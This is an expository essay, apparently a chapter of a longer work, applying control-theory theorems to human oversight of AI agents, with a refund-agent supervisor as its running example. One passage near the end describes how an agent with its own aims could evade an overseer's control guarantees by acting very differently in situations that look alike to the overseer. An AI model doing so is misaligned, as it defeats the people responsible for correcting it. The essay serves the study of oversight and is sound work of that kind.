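Wentworth repaired the theorem in stages. In his first version, the regulator sees an observation instead of the system's state, and must choose actions that maximize expected utility, a numerical score for how good the outcomes are on average. The best action then depends only on how probable each state of the system is, given the observation. If two observations give the same probabilities, a regulator without needless variation responds to both in the same way. It therefore behaves as if it had first worked out the probabilities, though it may not have, since a long list that pairs observations with actions would produce the same behaviour.

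Wentworth split the information into two parts to force the regulator to hold a model. The regulator receives the first part and stores a summary of it. Later it receives the second part, which specifies the decision it has to make, and it acts on both the summary and the second part.

Suppose an employee reads a refund agent's logs in the evening and leaves a note for a colleague, who will decide in the morning whether to stop the agent. Leaving a faulty agent running costs $1,000, and stopping the agent costs c dollars, so stopping is better if the probability of a fault is greater than c/1,000. If c is always 500, the employee only has to write "stop" or "run". But suppose c can be anything from 0 to 1,000, and the colleague learns it only in the morning. With c at 250, the colleague should stop the agent if the chance of a fault is 30 percent but not if it is 20 percent, so the note has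 to distinguish the two. The same is true of any two different probabilities, so the note must give the probability itself, and nothing else in the logs would help the colleague decide.

Wentworth proved this in general. The smallest summary that still allows optimal decisions is equivalent to the probabilities that the first observation leaves for the states of the system. The proof needs four conditions:

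- The regulator's decisions are optimal.
- Information arrives in more than one part, and the regulator has to keep some of it until it decides.
- Storing information is costly, so the regulator keeps as little as it can.
- For any two different sets of probabilities, some later decision has a different best answer under each.

That is a demanding requirement. An employee who makes good but imperfect decisions, or who has room for a longer note, can write the note in many other ways. The model is also smaller than the word suggests. In the example, it is a single number that doesn't describe how the agent works, though the employee still needs some idea of how faults show up in the logs to work out that number.

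### The internal model principle

In 1976, Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham published the internal model principle, a theorem from control engineering that uses a more exact notion of a model. *The Internal Model Principle of Control Theory* (Wonham, 2018) states informally that a good controller contains a model of the dynamics that generate the signals it has to track. The same reasoning applies to disturbances the controller has to cancel. Engineers call the source of these signals the exosystem.

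To see why the principle holds, suppose that a disturbance persists but the error has gone to zero and stays there. A regulator that acts only on the error now receives no input, yet it must still cancel the disturbance exactly at every moment. It must therefore generate the right sequence of corrections by itself.

Take a constant disturbance that pushes a room d = 10 degrees off its target. If the correction at step t is uₜ, the error is eₜ = d − uₜ. Let the regulator use integral action and add half of each error to its correction:

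uₜ₊₁ = uₜ + ½eₜ.

The error falls from 10 to 5 to 2.5 and so on towards zero, while the correction rises to 10. Once the error is zero, the rule reduces to uₜ₊₁ = uₜ. The disturbance follows the same rule, dₜ₊₁ = dₜ, and this rule is the whole internal model. It includes neither the size of the disturbance nor any fact about the house. If the heater delivers only 0.9 of each correction, the error still shrinks to zero, but the correction settles at 11.1 instead of 10.

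If the disturbance instead repeats the sequence 0, 10, 10, 0, −10, −10, which is a sine wave sampled six times per cycle, the integral regulator makes the errors larger. Once the errors settle into a pattern, they swing between 13.3 and −13.3, whereas with no regulator they would stay between 10 and −10. Cancelling the wave requires a correction that keeps changing, but the regulator holds its correction constant when the error is zero.

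Each value of this wave is the previous value minus the one before it: dₜ₊₁ = dₜ − dₜ₋₁. (For a wave with a different period, dₜ has a coefficient other than 1.) A regulator can include the same rule:

uₜ₊₁ = uₜ − uₜ₋₁ + ½(eₜ − eₜ₋₁).

If the regulator starts when the disturbance first reaches 10, the errors are 10, 5, −2.5, −3.75, −0.6, 1.6, 1.1 and −0.2, and they continue to die away. The designer had to know the period of the wave but not its height or timing, which the regulator gets from the errors.

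In both cases the regulator contains a copy of the disturbance's dynamics, not of the regulated system. The control theorists Hämäläinen and Pohjolainen show that such a controller divides into a part that contains the copy and a part that stabilizes the loop. The stabilizing part depends on the regulated system. If the heater were more than four times as strong as the designer assumed, each correction by the integral regulator would overshoot by more than the last. But according to Ruffini, the principle requires no model of the regulated system beyond what is needed to stabilize it and detect its relevant states.

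Wonham proves the principle under four assumptions. The loop must settle into a pattern that the exosystem determines, the error must be exactly zero, the regulator must respond only to errors, and the exosystem's state must be reflected in the regulator's state. He also shows that if the error has to stay at zero despite small changes in the system and its surroundings, the regulator must use feedback from the error as well as contain the copy.

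The requirement disappears if some error is acceptable. High gain reduces errors without any copy of their source. Ruffini gives the example of an ordinary on/off thermostat, which contains no integrator and therefore lets the temperature cycle within a narrow band that people find comfortable. The principle is also strongest for linear systems, in which effects are proportional to their causes and add together, and engineers have no equally general version for nonlinear ones. A refund agent that reads free text is very unlikely to be linear.

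An exosystem also has to run by itself. Wonham compares it to an orchestra, with the regulator and the regulated system as an attentive but passive audience. A weekly rise in refund claims might fit this description, and a supervisor who wanted to stop it from affecting the budget at all would need a procedure with a weekly cycle built in. An agent that changes its behaviour in response to its supervisor is not an exosystem, so the principle does not apply to it.

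### Beliefs in the eye of an observer

Researchers in artificial life have built many machines that carry out tasks with no apparent model. *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) proves that an observer can still interpret every good regulator as having beliefs about its environment. The proof requires only that the regulator and the environment be deterministic and change in discrete steps.

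By their definition, a regulator is good if there is a set of joint states of the regulator and its environment that are all acceptable, and the system can't leave that set once it is in it. For example, a thermostat might have two states, "on" and "off". The room warms from 19°C to 21°C in one step when the heater is on and cools back to 19°C when it is off, and the thermostat switches at each reading. The pairs "on, 19" and "off, 21" form such a set, since each leads to the other. To find the beliefs, the observer lists the environment states that occur with each regulator state in this set. "On" counts as the belief that the room is at 19°C and "off" as the belief that it is at 21°C, and each new reading updates these beliefs correctly. Virgo and colleagues showed that this procedure works for every good regulator.

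The theorem is so general because it allows trivial beliefs. A doorstop keeps a door open and has only one state, so the observer can attribute only one, unchanging belief to it. A detective who questions witnesses and eliminates suspects is at the other extreme. An overseer who holds an agent's stop button down all day is closer to the doorstop. Virgo and colleagues stress that the beliefs belong to the observer as much as to the regulator, and they reject the idea that a designer must start by building a model. If an overseer succeeds, we can describe the overseer as having a model of the agent, but this gives no reason to think an overseer without one would fail.

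### Regulation as compression

Ruffini uses a third meaning of "model", shared information. The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of a record x is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints it. Ruffini compares the record of a system's output with the regulator switched on and switched off. If the record is simpler with the regulator on, by Δ bits, the regulator counts as good. It contains a model if it shares information with the world, where

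M(W:R) = K(W) + K(R) − K(W, R)

is the number of bits saved by describing the world W and the regulator R together instead of separately. Ruffini assumes that both are deterministic programs, and that every extra bit in a program halves its prior probability. The main result is a bound on the probability of any particular pair, given the record:

P(W, R | record) ≤ C × 2^M(W:R) × 2^(−Δ),

with C a constant. Ruffini concludes that if Δ is large, the regulator very probably shares a lot of information with the world.

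This approach does not require linearity or perfect regulation, so even the on/off thermostat can count as a good regulator. Nobody can compute K exactly, but an ordinary file compressor gives an upper limit on it. A company could compress logs from an agent running with and without oversight and compare their sizes.

The conclusion is harder to accept. Suppose an agent's log takes a million bits to describe when the agent runs and a few dozen when an off switch keeps it idle. Δ is then nearly a million bits, and by Ruffini's reasoning the switch should share about that much information with the agent and its surroundings. But a program that only outputs "off" is a few bits long, so it can't share more than a few bits. The bound doesn't exclude such a switch. Ruffini mentions a sharper version that also contains the factor 2^(−K(R)). Since M(W:R) cannot exceed K(R), apart from small correction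 terms, shared information can at best make up for the extra length of a complicated regulator, and never makes it more probable than a simple switch that works equally well.

### World models in general agents

The most demanding notion of a model comes from *General agents contain world models*, by Richens, Abel and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025). Their world model gives, to within some error, the probability that the environment moves to state s′ when the agent takes action a in state s, for every combination of s, a and s′. They proved that any agent good enough at a wide range of multi-step goals has such a model encoded in its policy, however its developers trained it.

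The proof assumes an environment with finitely many states and at least two actions, in which every state can be reached from every other and the transition probabilities never change. The agent observes the full state. For every goal made up of at most n successive subgoals, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

The proof gives a procedure for extracting the model by offering the agent a series of bets. Say a machine works on 70 percent of tries. We ask the agent to achieve one of two things over ten tries, either "at most k successes" or "more than k successes", and to show by its first action which one it is aiming for. With k = 6, "more than 6" is the better bet, at 65 percent. With k = 7, "at most 7" is better, at 62 percent. The choice of a perfect agent therefore flips between 6 and 7, and from this we can infer that the machine works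 on roughly 70 percent of tries. An agent that can handle longer goals allows more tries and a finer estimate. In general, the error in the estimate of P is at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For an agent with δ = 0.1 and n = 101, this error bound is about 0.07 when P is 0.5. When P is 0.01, the bound is about 0.015, which is larger than P itself, so an agent can meet all the conditions and still assign zero probability to a one-in-a-hundred event. This is a reason to doubt that a competent overseer will automatically know about rare failures.

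Richens and colleagues tested a version of the procedure on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. All the agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumptions, but the average error of the extracted models still fell in proportion to 1/√n. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random and to agents that see only part of the state, provided δ is below one half. The extension depends on goals that refer to the true state of the environment. Cifuentes notes that an agent whose goals refer only to what it observes can be optimal without knowing the underlying world. A supervisor whose only task is to keep the reported refund total under a limit has a goal of this kind.

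To apply the theorem to oversight, we treat the overseer as the agent and the AI system as the environment. An overseer who could steer the system through any long sequence of states on request would need an accurate model of it. But few overseers have to do this. Most have one standing goal, such as keeping losses below some level, and the theorem requires success at many different goals. Richens and colleagues also proved that if an agent is optimal only for goals that its very next action must achieve, nobody can put any useful bound on the environment's probabilities by studying the agent's policy. So a rule such as "block any payment over the cap" can work even if the overseer has no model of the AI system.

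The theorem fits AI agents themselves much better, because developers want them to be good at many long tasks. An agent that succeeds at these tasks has a model of its surroundings, which may include its supervisor. Richens and colleagues suggest that an overseer who can't model a complicated environment could extract the model from the agent, and the extracted model would improve as the agent became more capable. But the agent would have to pursue many artificial goals as competently as its real ones, and nobody has shown that the procedure works in an environment as complicated as a company's payment system. The procedure also yields only a model of the environment, and an overseer who wants to predict the agent must know its goals as well.

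### How much an overseer needs to know

None of these theorems shows that an overseer needs a full model of the agent. The pessimistic argument fails because its first premise is true only of something much weaker than a full model, such as a policy or an observer's interpretation, while its second premise is about a complete account of how the agent works. People routinely have policies for dealing with things they can't model, such as taking a feverish child to a doctor.

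What an overseer needs to know depends on its job. To hold the refund total under a cap, the overseer may only need to read the total and know that blocking payments lowers it. To cancel a recurring disturbance exactly, it needs to know the disturbance's pattern. If the cost of stopping the agent changes from day to day, it needs to know how likely a fault is. Only steering the agent towards whatever goal comes up requires something close to a full model, and even that model can leave out rare events.

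A defender of the argument could say that oversight of advanced agents will become this last kind of job. In an emergency, overseers may have to repair unforeseen damage in an unplanned order, using an agent that is part of the problem. This worry is reasonable, and it gives developers a reason to prefer agents that are safe to stop, because their overseers can then use a simple policy. Finding a policy can also take more knowledge than using one. The supervisor in the refund example needs only three entries of the table each day, but whoever wrote the rule had to learn, from a model or by trial and error, which three were right. Trial and error may not be an option with an agent whose mistakes are serious.

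## How much ignorance feedback can make up for

Most regulators work from a model that is partly wrong, and some start with hardly any model. Feedback can make up for some of this ignorance, and control theorists have calculated exactly how much for several kinds of it. The mildest kind is having a model that is nearly right.

### Small gain

The gain of a system is the largest factor by which it can magnify a signal. (Engineers measure a signal's size by squaring it, adding up the squares over time and taking the square root.) If two stable systems with gains γ₁ and γ₂ form a loop, a disturbance that travels once round it comes back multiplied by at most γ₁γ₂. If this product is less than 1, every further trip leaves less of the disturbance, and the total stays finite. *Frequency Domain Analysis*, a chapter of Åström and Murray's textbook *Feedback Systems*, presents this as the small-gain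 theorem: if γ₁γ₂ < 1, the loop is stable, and its gain is at most

γ₁ / (1 − γ₁γ₂).

With gains of 2 and 0.4, for example, the loop magnifies a disturbance at most 2/(1 − 0.8) = 10 times. The theorem also holds for nonlinear systems, and applying it requires knowing only the two gains.

The test uses so little information that many stable loops fail it. The heating regulator with K = 9, for example, fails because the gain round its loop is 9, but its corrections oppose errors and cut them to a tenth.

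Engineers get more out of the theorem by applying it to the error in their model. Suppose a regulator would stabilize the modelled system, but the true system's response differs from the model's by a fraction δ, which may vary with frequency. Let T be the share of a measurement error that reaches the outcome, which was K/(1 + K) for the heater. The true loop is stable if the unmodelled part is itself stable and

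|δ| < 1/|T| at every frequency.

Åström and Murray apply this to a car's cruise control. At the least favourable frequency, the regulator tolerates an error of up to 87 percent in the model of the car. For variations about 14 times as fast, it tolerates an error five times the size of the response the model predicts, because it hardly reacts to such fast variations. A simple model is often enough if it is accurate near the frequency at which the loop gain falls to 1.

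### Alike alone, different in a loop

It is natural to judge a model by comparing its behaviour with that of the real system. Åström and Murray give two pairs of systems for which this comparison is misleading. They write the first pair as

100/(s + 1) and 100/(s − 1).

This notation is shorthand for differential equations in which the outcome x changes at the rate −x + 100u in the first system and x + 100u in the second, where u is the regulator's action. If the regulator does nothing, a deviation dies away in the first system and grows without limit in the second. Under unit feedback, the regulator sets u = r − x, where r is the target, and the rates become −101x + 100r and −99x + 100r. Both systems then settle within a few hundredths of a second, the first at 0.99 of the target and the second at 1.01.

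The second pair is

100/(s + 1) and 100/((s + 1)(0.025s + 1)²).

The extra factor stands for two short lags of 0.025 seconds each, such as an actuator and a sensor might add. After a change of input, both systems take several seconds to settle, and on a graph their responses are almost the same. Under unit feedback the first settles quickly. The second obeys the equation

0.000625s³ + 0.050625s² + 1.05s + 101 = 0,

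and a cubic like this one describes a stable system only if the product of the middle coefficients is larger than the product of the outer ones. Here the products are 0.053 and 0.063, so the loop is unstable. The outcome swings about seven times a second, and the swings double in size roughly every half second. If the designer replaced the 100 with anything below 84, the loop would be stable. High gain makes the regulator react to fast variations, which are the ones the simple model gets wrong.

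The Vinnicombe metric measures how different two systems are for the purposes of feedback, on a scale from 0 to 1. The first pair are 0.02 apart and the second pair 0.98. Vinnicombe recommended keeping the distance between a model and the true system below 1/3.

Although an AI agent is not a linear system like those in these examples, they suggest that evaluations can mislead when they test an agent without its supervisor. Two versions of a refund agent could get the same score on a set of test claims, but one could still cause wild swings in the monthly total once a supervisor started to correct it, for instance because it takes a few days longer to adjust to a correction.

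### Optimal regulators without a safety margin

The best regulator for a model may not tolerate even small errors in that model. In the linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) method, the designer writes down a linear model with normally distributed noise and computes the regulator that minimizes a weighted sum of squared errors and squared effort. When such a regulator has access to the whole state of the system, it has a guaranteed margin for error and will remain stable even if its actuator has little more than half the expected strength. *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* (Doyle, 1978) showed that no margin is guaranteed when the regulator has to estimate the state from noisy measurements.

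Doyle's proof is an example with two state variables. Let m be the true strength of the actuator divided by its strength in the model. The loop can be stable only if

m < 1 + 1/(df), with d = 2 + √(4 + σ) and f = 2 + √(4 + q).

Here q is the weight the designer puts on errors, and σ is the strength of the noise that drives the system. If both are 1, the loop becomes unstable when the actuator is 6 percent stronger than expected, and if both are 10,000, 0.01 percent is enough. Designers at the time often raised q or σ because they believed this made a regulator less sensitive.

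A regulator that responds to the measured outcome and its rate of change, with a weight of 6 on the rate, keeps the same system stable for any actuator with more than a third of the expected strength. The system itself is therefore not especially delicate, although this regulator performs worse by the designer's own measure. Doyle showed that an LQG regulator can be fragile, not that every one is, and he concluded that designers have to check the margins of each design. The same caution applies to a supervisor who has optimized spot checks and penalties for the current version of an agent, since the developer may update the agent.

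### Finding out by trying

In the first calculation, the only information the heated plate's regulator strictly needed was which way its action pushes. A regulator with a memory can start without even that. Suppose an error x doubles at each step, and the regulator's action u is then either added or subtracted, but the regulator has no information about which. It first tries u = −2x. If the action is added, the error disappears. If the action is subtracted, the error becomes 4x, which shows the regulator the sign, and its next action removes the error.

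*Robust Stabilization of Discrete-Time Linear Systems Requires Nonlinear Dynamic Feedback* (Shakouri, Heidema and van Waarde, 2026) proved a general version. A single regulator can stabilize every system in a closed and bounded set of linear systems, provided that each one could be stabilized if it were known. The regulator has a finite list of candidate responses and uses one for as long as the state shrinks at the rate expected under that candidate. When it doesn't, the regulator moves on to the next. In a simulation of a two-wheeled, Segway-like robot with five physical parameters uncertain by 5 percent, the list had 108 candidates. The regulator rejected 23 of them and settled on the 24th after 3.1 seconds.

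Shakouri and colleagues also proved that for some sets of systems, no rule that depends only on the present state will work. One such set contains a system whose next error is twice the current error plus the action, and systems whose next error is b times the action, for every b from −1 to 1. If the rule's action is always smaller than the error, the error in the first system grows forever. If the action is at least as large as the error for some nonzero error, one of the other systems turns that action back into the same error at every step. The regulator therefore has to remember how the system responded to its earlier actions.

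This is good news for an overseer who starts out ignorant, but Shakouri and colleagues assume a linear system without noise. Without those assumptions, there are some systems that no regulator can control.

### Growth of order four

Guo, in *Exploring the Capability and Limits of the Feedback Mechanism*, surveys a series of theorems that cover every possible feedback law. The regulator may choose its action by any rule at all from everything it has observed so far. In the simplest case, the outcome y obeys

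yₜ₊₁ = θyₜᵇ + uₜ + wₜ₊₁,

where u is the regulator's action and w is normally distributed noise. The regulator knows the exponent b but not the coefficient θ. With b = 2, an outcome twice as large has an effect four times as large on the next step.

If the exponent b is below the critical value of 4, the regulator can estimate θ by least squares, cancel the estimated term and keep the outcome bounded. If b is 4 or more, every feedback law leaves some probability that the outcome grows without limit, faster than exponentially.

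Without noise there would be no such limit. One observation would reveal θ exactly, and the regulator could cancel the term whatever the exponent. Noise leaves an error in the estimate, and the system magnifies that error. A rough calculation gives the right threshold. Suppose the noise is about 1 in size. An observation made when the outcome was yₜ₋₁ gives θ to within about 1/yₜ₋₁ᵇ. The regulator uses this estimate when the outcome is yₜ, so the part that it fails to cancel is about (yₜ/yₜ₋₁)ᵇ. If aₜ is the power of ten in yₜ, then

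aₜ₊₁ = b(aₜ − aₜ₋₁).

The table starts from an outcome of 10 and an initial guess for θ that is wrong by 1.

| Exponent b | Successive sizes of the outcome |
|---|---|
| 2 | 10, 10², 10², 1 |
| 3 | 10, 10³, 10⁶, 10⁹, 10⁹, 1 |
| 4 | 10, 10⁴, 10¹², 10³², 10⁸⁰, and so on |

With b below 4 the powers rise and then fall, and the outcome returns to the size of the noise. With b at 4 or above they can rise forever. (Algebraically, the equation z² − bz + b = 0 has real solutions only if b ≥ 4.)

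In the row for b = 3, the regulator succeeds, but only after the outcome has reached a billion. The positive half of the theorem therefore guarantees much less than a supervisor would usually need, because "stabilizable" means only that the outcome stays finite.

Three results from 2020 and 2026 show how the threshold depends on what the regulator doesn't know. If it also doesn't know how strongly its action affects the outcome, the critical exponent falls from 4 to 3. *A Polynomial Criterion for Adaptive Stabilization of Discrete-Time Stochastic Nonlinear Systems* (Liu, 2026) proves this for random noise and extends it to sums of several power terms. With one term, the condition is the earlier one with b + 1 in place of b.

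The regulator may also be unsure of the exponent. *Fundamental Limits of Adaptive Stabilization with an Unknown Growth Exponent* (Liu, 2026) showed that the critical value stays at 4 if the exponent must be one of a finite list of values, but falls to 3√3/2, or about 2.6, if it can lie anywhere in an interval, however short. A regulator can therefore cope if the exponent is known to be either 3.5 or 3.6, but not if it could be anywhere between them. The range is the same in both cases, so its width is a poor guide to how much harm the uncertainty does. An overseer who can reduce the possible explanations of an agent's behaviour to a short list may gain more than one who narrows the range of a continuous estimate.

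The limit of 4 on the exponent also doesn't apply to all systems. *Stabilizability Theorems on Discrete-time Nonlinear Uncertain Systems* (2020) proves that some systems with several unknown parameters can grow exponentially fast and still be stabilizable. But Guo notes that with enough unknown coefficients, a system with any leading exponent above 1 can be impossible to control.

### A completely unknown system

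In the next case the regulator doesn't know even the form of the equation. The outcome obeys

yₜ₊₁ = f(yₜ) + uₜ + wₜ₊₁,

where f could be any function whose steepness is limited and the disturbance w is bounded. Xie and Guo (2000), in *How much Uncertainty can be Dealt with by Feedback?*, measured steepness by a number L. For any two outcomes x and y, the values f(x) and f(y) may differ by about L times the distance between x and y, plus a fixed allowance. The allowance means that jumps of limited size don't count. They proved that one feedback law can stabilize every such system if

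L < 3/2 + √2 ≈ 2.91,

and that at or above this value, every feedback law fails on some system in the class.

Under the successful law, the regulator finds the past outcome nearest to the present one, assumes that the system will react as it did then, and cancels that reaction. If the nearest past outcome is very close, the regulator aims for the target. Otherwise it aims for the middle of the range it has explored, where it will have the most experience to draw on.

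The strange number comes from a race between the regulator's errors and the range it has explored. Let R be the width of that range, and suppose the latest outcome fell outside the earlier range by a distance d. The regulator's guess about f can then be wrong by Ld. Since it aims for the middle, the next outcome can miss the middle by Ld and fall outside the range by

Ld − R/2.

Suppose the first two outcomes are 1 apart. If L = 2, the next three outcomes fall outside the range of earlier ones by 1.5, 1.75 and 1.375. The range is then 5.6 wide, the next outcome falls inside it, and the range stops growing. If L = 3, the distances are 2.5, 5.75, 12.6 and 26.9, and they keep growing forever. The behavior changes at exactly L = 3/2 + √2.

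A system with L below 1 settles without help, so feedback raises the limit on L from 1 to 2.91. Xie and Guo showed that this limit rises further if the regulator knows more about the system, for instance that it reacts symmetrically to positive and negative outcomes.

*Feedback Capacity over Networks* (2017) refers to 3/2 + √2 as the Xie–Guo constant and raises the question of whether networks have a similar critical value. Liu (2026), in *A Game-Theoretic Characterization of Feedback Capability for Fully Coupled Vector-Valued Nonparametric Systems*, answered a related question for systems with d outcomes that can all affect one another. The critical value exists for every d, and for large d it is approximately

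1 + (log d)/(2d),

where log is the natural logarithm. It is at least 1.4 for two outcomes, but below 1.141 for 100 and below 1.02 for 1,000. With many outcomes, a system can keep moving in directions the regulator has never seen, so past experience is of little use. At d = 1,000, feedback can no longer guarantee control of an unknown system whose errors may grow by 2 percent per step.

This seems the most worrying of these results for the oversight of AI agents, which affect many things at once. But it holds only if the regulator knows nothing about which outcomes affect which. If a supervisor knows that 1,000 quantities don't affect one another, each is a separate problem with the old limit of 2.91. Ashby's water bath had the same advantage, since it dealt with its disturbances one at a time.

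### How often the regulator acts

The thresholds so far apply to regulators that act in steps. A regulator that reacts continuously can stabilize many systems that grow too fast for one that acts in steps, because it can correct an error before it grows. Guo gives a theorem that connects the two cases. Suppose the outcome x changes continuously at the rate f(x) + u, where f is unknown but never larger than L|x| plus a constant. The regulator measures x once every h units of time and holds its action u fixed in between.

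- If Lh is less than log 4, or about 1.39, a regulator can stabilize every such system.
- If Lh is greater than 7.53, every regulator fails on some system. In the worst case the outcome grows by a factor of at least Lh/2 per interval.

The theorems in the survey leave the range between these values undecided. Suppose errors can grow at a rate of up to 100 percent of their size per hour, so L = 1. A supervisor who checks every 80 minutes can keep them bounded, but one who checks every eight hours has no guarantee of doing so, and in the worst case the errors quadruple between checks. The supervisor could remove this limit by checking more often, without learning more about the agent.

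Continuous feedback also explains much of the success of PID control. A PID controller adds three terms, proportional to the error, its accumulated sum (integral action) and its rate of change. Guo (2019) reported in *Feedback and Uncertainty* that such controllers run more than 95 percent of the control loops in process industries, although most of the theory covered only linear systems. He and Cheng Zhao had proved a theorem for nonlinear systems in which an object moves under an unknown force that may depend on its position and velocity. The designer needs to know only L₁, a limit on how steeply the force can change with position, and L₂, the corresponding limit for velocity. A whole region of settings for the three terms will then bring the object to its target from any starting point, under any force within those limits.

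The linear case is easy to check. If the force is a times the position plus b times the velocity, the loop is stable when kₚ > a, k_d > b, kᵢ > 0 and

(kₚ − a)(k_d − b) > kᵢ,

where kₚ, kᵢ and k_d are the weights on the error, its sum and its rate of change. If a and b can be anything between −1 and 1, the settings kₚ = 3, kᵢ = 1 and k_d = 3 always work, because the left side is at least 4. For nonlinear forces, the theorem requires a somewhat larger margin. Three fixed numbers are then enough for infinitely many possible systems, and the controller doesn't have to learn anything. But the theorem assumes that the controller measures and acts without interruption and can push as hard as necessary.

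### Hidden modes

A regulator may know every way in which a system can behave and still not know which way it is behaving now. In Guo's simplest example, the system has two modes. In each mode, the outcome is multiplied by a known number, A₁ or A₂, before the regulator's action and some noise are added. The system switches mode with probability p at each step, and the regulator can't see the switch. Guo reports that a regulator can keep the average squared outcome bounded if and only if

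(A₂ − A₁)² p(1 − p) < 1.

When the outcome is large, the regulator can infer from the last step which mode the system was in, but not whether it has just switched. Its best action is to cancel the average effect, giving weight 1 − p to the old mode and p to the other. The left side of the condition is the multiplier's remaining variance. If it is below 1, each step shrinks the average squared outcome, apart from new noise.

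At p = 0.5, the modes may differ by anything less than 2. At p = 0.1, they may differ by up to 3.33, since the regulator's guess is usually right. The limit is also 3.33 at p = 0.9, because a system that nearly always switches is just as predictable. How unstable the modes are makes no difference, so multipliers of 100 and 101 are acceptable at any p, while multipliers of −1.5 and 1.5 are too far apart if p is 0.5.

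The condition concerns an average, which rare events can dominate. Suppose the modes differ by 3.5 and p is 0.1, so the left side is 1.10. With the regulator's best guess, an error shrinks to about a third of its size on nine steps out of ten and roughly triples on the tenth. In a typical run the outcome stays small most of the time, but occasional long bursts make its average square grow without limit. Whether this counts as a loss of control depends on how much harm a burst does.

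AI services can have hidden modes of this kind. For example, a provider might send some requests to a cheaper model without telling the shop that runs the refund agent. Guo's condition implies that the shop would benefit if the provider made the two models more alike or switched between them less often. Labeling each decision with the model that made it would help even more, because the condition no longer applies if the shop can see the mode before it acts.

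### What learning costs

Even a regulator that eventually succeeds makes errors while it learns, but sometimes these add up slowly. In Guo's problem with one unknown coefficient and b below 4, the total squared error beyond the unavoidable noise grows only as the logarithm of the number of steps, so the average excess squared error per step falls towards zero.

Not knowing which way an action pushes can also make the worst case far worse, even with feedback. Suppose a quantity starts at 1 and doubles at each step, and an action takes n steps to reach it. A regulator that knows whether its action pushes up or down can cancel the quantity at step n, after it has peaked at 2ⁿ⁻¹. A regulator that doesn't know must wait until step n to see what its first action did, and a correction based on this arrives only at step 2n. Until then, any action that lowers the quantity in one of the two possible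 cases raises it by the same amount in the other, so in at least one case the quantity is at least as large as if the regulator had done nothing. With n = 10, the worst-case peak rises from 512 to more than 500,000.

Chen and Hazan (2021), in *Black-Box Control for Linear Dynamical Systems*, proved that when a learner must control an unknown linear system in a single run, the extra control cost in the worst case grows at least exponentially with the size of the system, even without noise. Tsiamis and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Control Linear Systems can be Hard*, found that the amount of data a learner needs can also grow exponentially. The hard cases are systems in which the regulator's actions reach some parts only through a chain of others.

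Both results concern the worst systems in a class, and many systems are much easier to control. In both, the regulator also has to learn on the live system. Overseers of software agents can often avoid this by testing a copy with fake money, where a peak of 500,000 does no harm. But the copy has to respond to corrections as the real system would, and the second textbook pair shows that this is hard to judge from the copy's behaviour alone.

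### What to measure in an AI agent

None of the papers on these thresholds measures an AI agent. Anyone applying the thresholds would first have to find out whether the agent's errors cause further errors. If a refund agent's overpayments on Monday have no effect on Tuesday's, then f is a constant, L is zero, and the supervisor is far from the limits. The thresholds become relevant if, for example, the agent treats its past decisions as precedents, so that one wrong refund leads to several more.

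A shop could test this by planting errors in a copy of the system and letting the agent run for one review period without correction. If 20 wrong precedents lead to 50 wrong decisions and 40 lead to 110, then 20 more errors at the start have produced 60 more at the end, a slope of 3. This is above the Xie–Guo limit, but the agent may still be controllable, because the impossibility theorem applies to a regulator that knows nothing about f except its steepness. Once the shop has found that errors roughly triple, it can use that to plan its corrections. A guarantee of control would need an upper bound on L, but the test can only show that L is at least 3, because it covers only the cases the shop has tried.

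The other quantities depend on the setting as much as on the agent. The shop would need to know how quickly errors grow compared with the time between reviews, how many of the outcomes it cares about affect one another, and how strong its corrections can be. In the theorems the regulator can make corrections of any size, but a team that can repair only 100 records a day may lose control of a system well below the thresholds. The theorems also leave out the option of resetting the system. Real supervisors who can restore yesterday's database and pause the agent can bring the outcome back to a known value whatever f is.

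Finally, the theorems need some limit on how the agent can change. Guo remarked in his 2019 lecture that many social, economic and future "intelligent" systems have objectives of their own and may not fit the traditional framework of control theory. Liu's work on systems with many outcomes partly covers them, because it treats regulation as a game in which the opponent sees each of the regulator's actions before choosing how the system will respond. The regulator still wins if the opponent's responses in any two situations differ by no more than L times the difference between the situations, plus a fixed allowance, and L is below the critical value. An agent with its own aims could break this condition by behaving very differently in two situations that look almost the same to its overseer, so an evaluator would have to bound how much the agent's behaviour can differ between such situations.

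## Instability, delay and the trade-offs of feedback

Better knowledge of the regulated system would loosen most of the limits described so far. Other limits remain even when the regulator has a perfect model, because feedback starts only after an error appears, and in some systems the error grows before the correction takes effect.

### Slow and fast disturbances

Suppose the supervisor of a refund agent compares each day's payouts with the budget and changes the next day's spending limit by g times the error. This is integral action, which the room heater used with g = 0.5. Suppose also that payouts equal the limit plus a disturbance that rises and falls in a regular cycle. The table gives the size of the remaining error as a multiple of the disturbance.

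| Disturbance | g = 0.5 | g = 1 | g = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cycle of 24 days | 0.49 | 0.26 | 0.18 |
| Cycle of 12 days | 0.84 | 0.52 | 0.36 |
| Cycle of 6 days | 1.15 | 1.00 | 0.76 |
| Reverses every day | 1.33 | 2.00 | 4.00 |

A larger g reduces errors that cycle slowly but makes fast ones worse. If payouts without correction would alternate daily between $100 too high and $100 too low, a supervisor with g = 1 doubles the error, even if it understands the agent perfectly, because each correction arrives a day late, after the error has reversed.

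The numbers in the table are values of the sensitivity function, S, which compares the error that remains with the disturbance that caused it. For the heater with gain K it was 1/(1 + K). In general,

S = 1/(1 + L),

where L describes what happens to a signal on one trip round the loop, including how far it lags. L depends on the frequency of the signal. When the lag reaches half a cycle, L is negative, and the correction adds to the error it should remove.

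The average of the logarithm of S over all frequencies, from a constant disturbance to one that reverses daily, is exactly zero in all three columns. The supervisor can choose at which frequencies errors shrink or grow, but cannot change this average. A regulator with a built-in copy of a six-day wave can cancel that wave completely, but then it has to amplify disturbances at some other frequencies.

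### Bode's integral

Hendrik Bode found the general law in the 1940s. For a regulator that acts continuously, it reads

∫₀^∞ ln|S(iω)| dω = π Σ Re(pₖ).

Here ω is the frequency in radians per second (a full cycle is 2π radians), and Re(pₖ) is the growth rate of the k-th unstable mode. If the loop has no unstable modes, the total is zero, and any improvement at some frequencies comes with an equal deterioration at others. Unstable modes, including any inside the regulator, make the total positive, so the deterioration outweighs the improvement.

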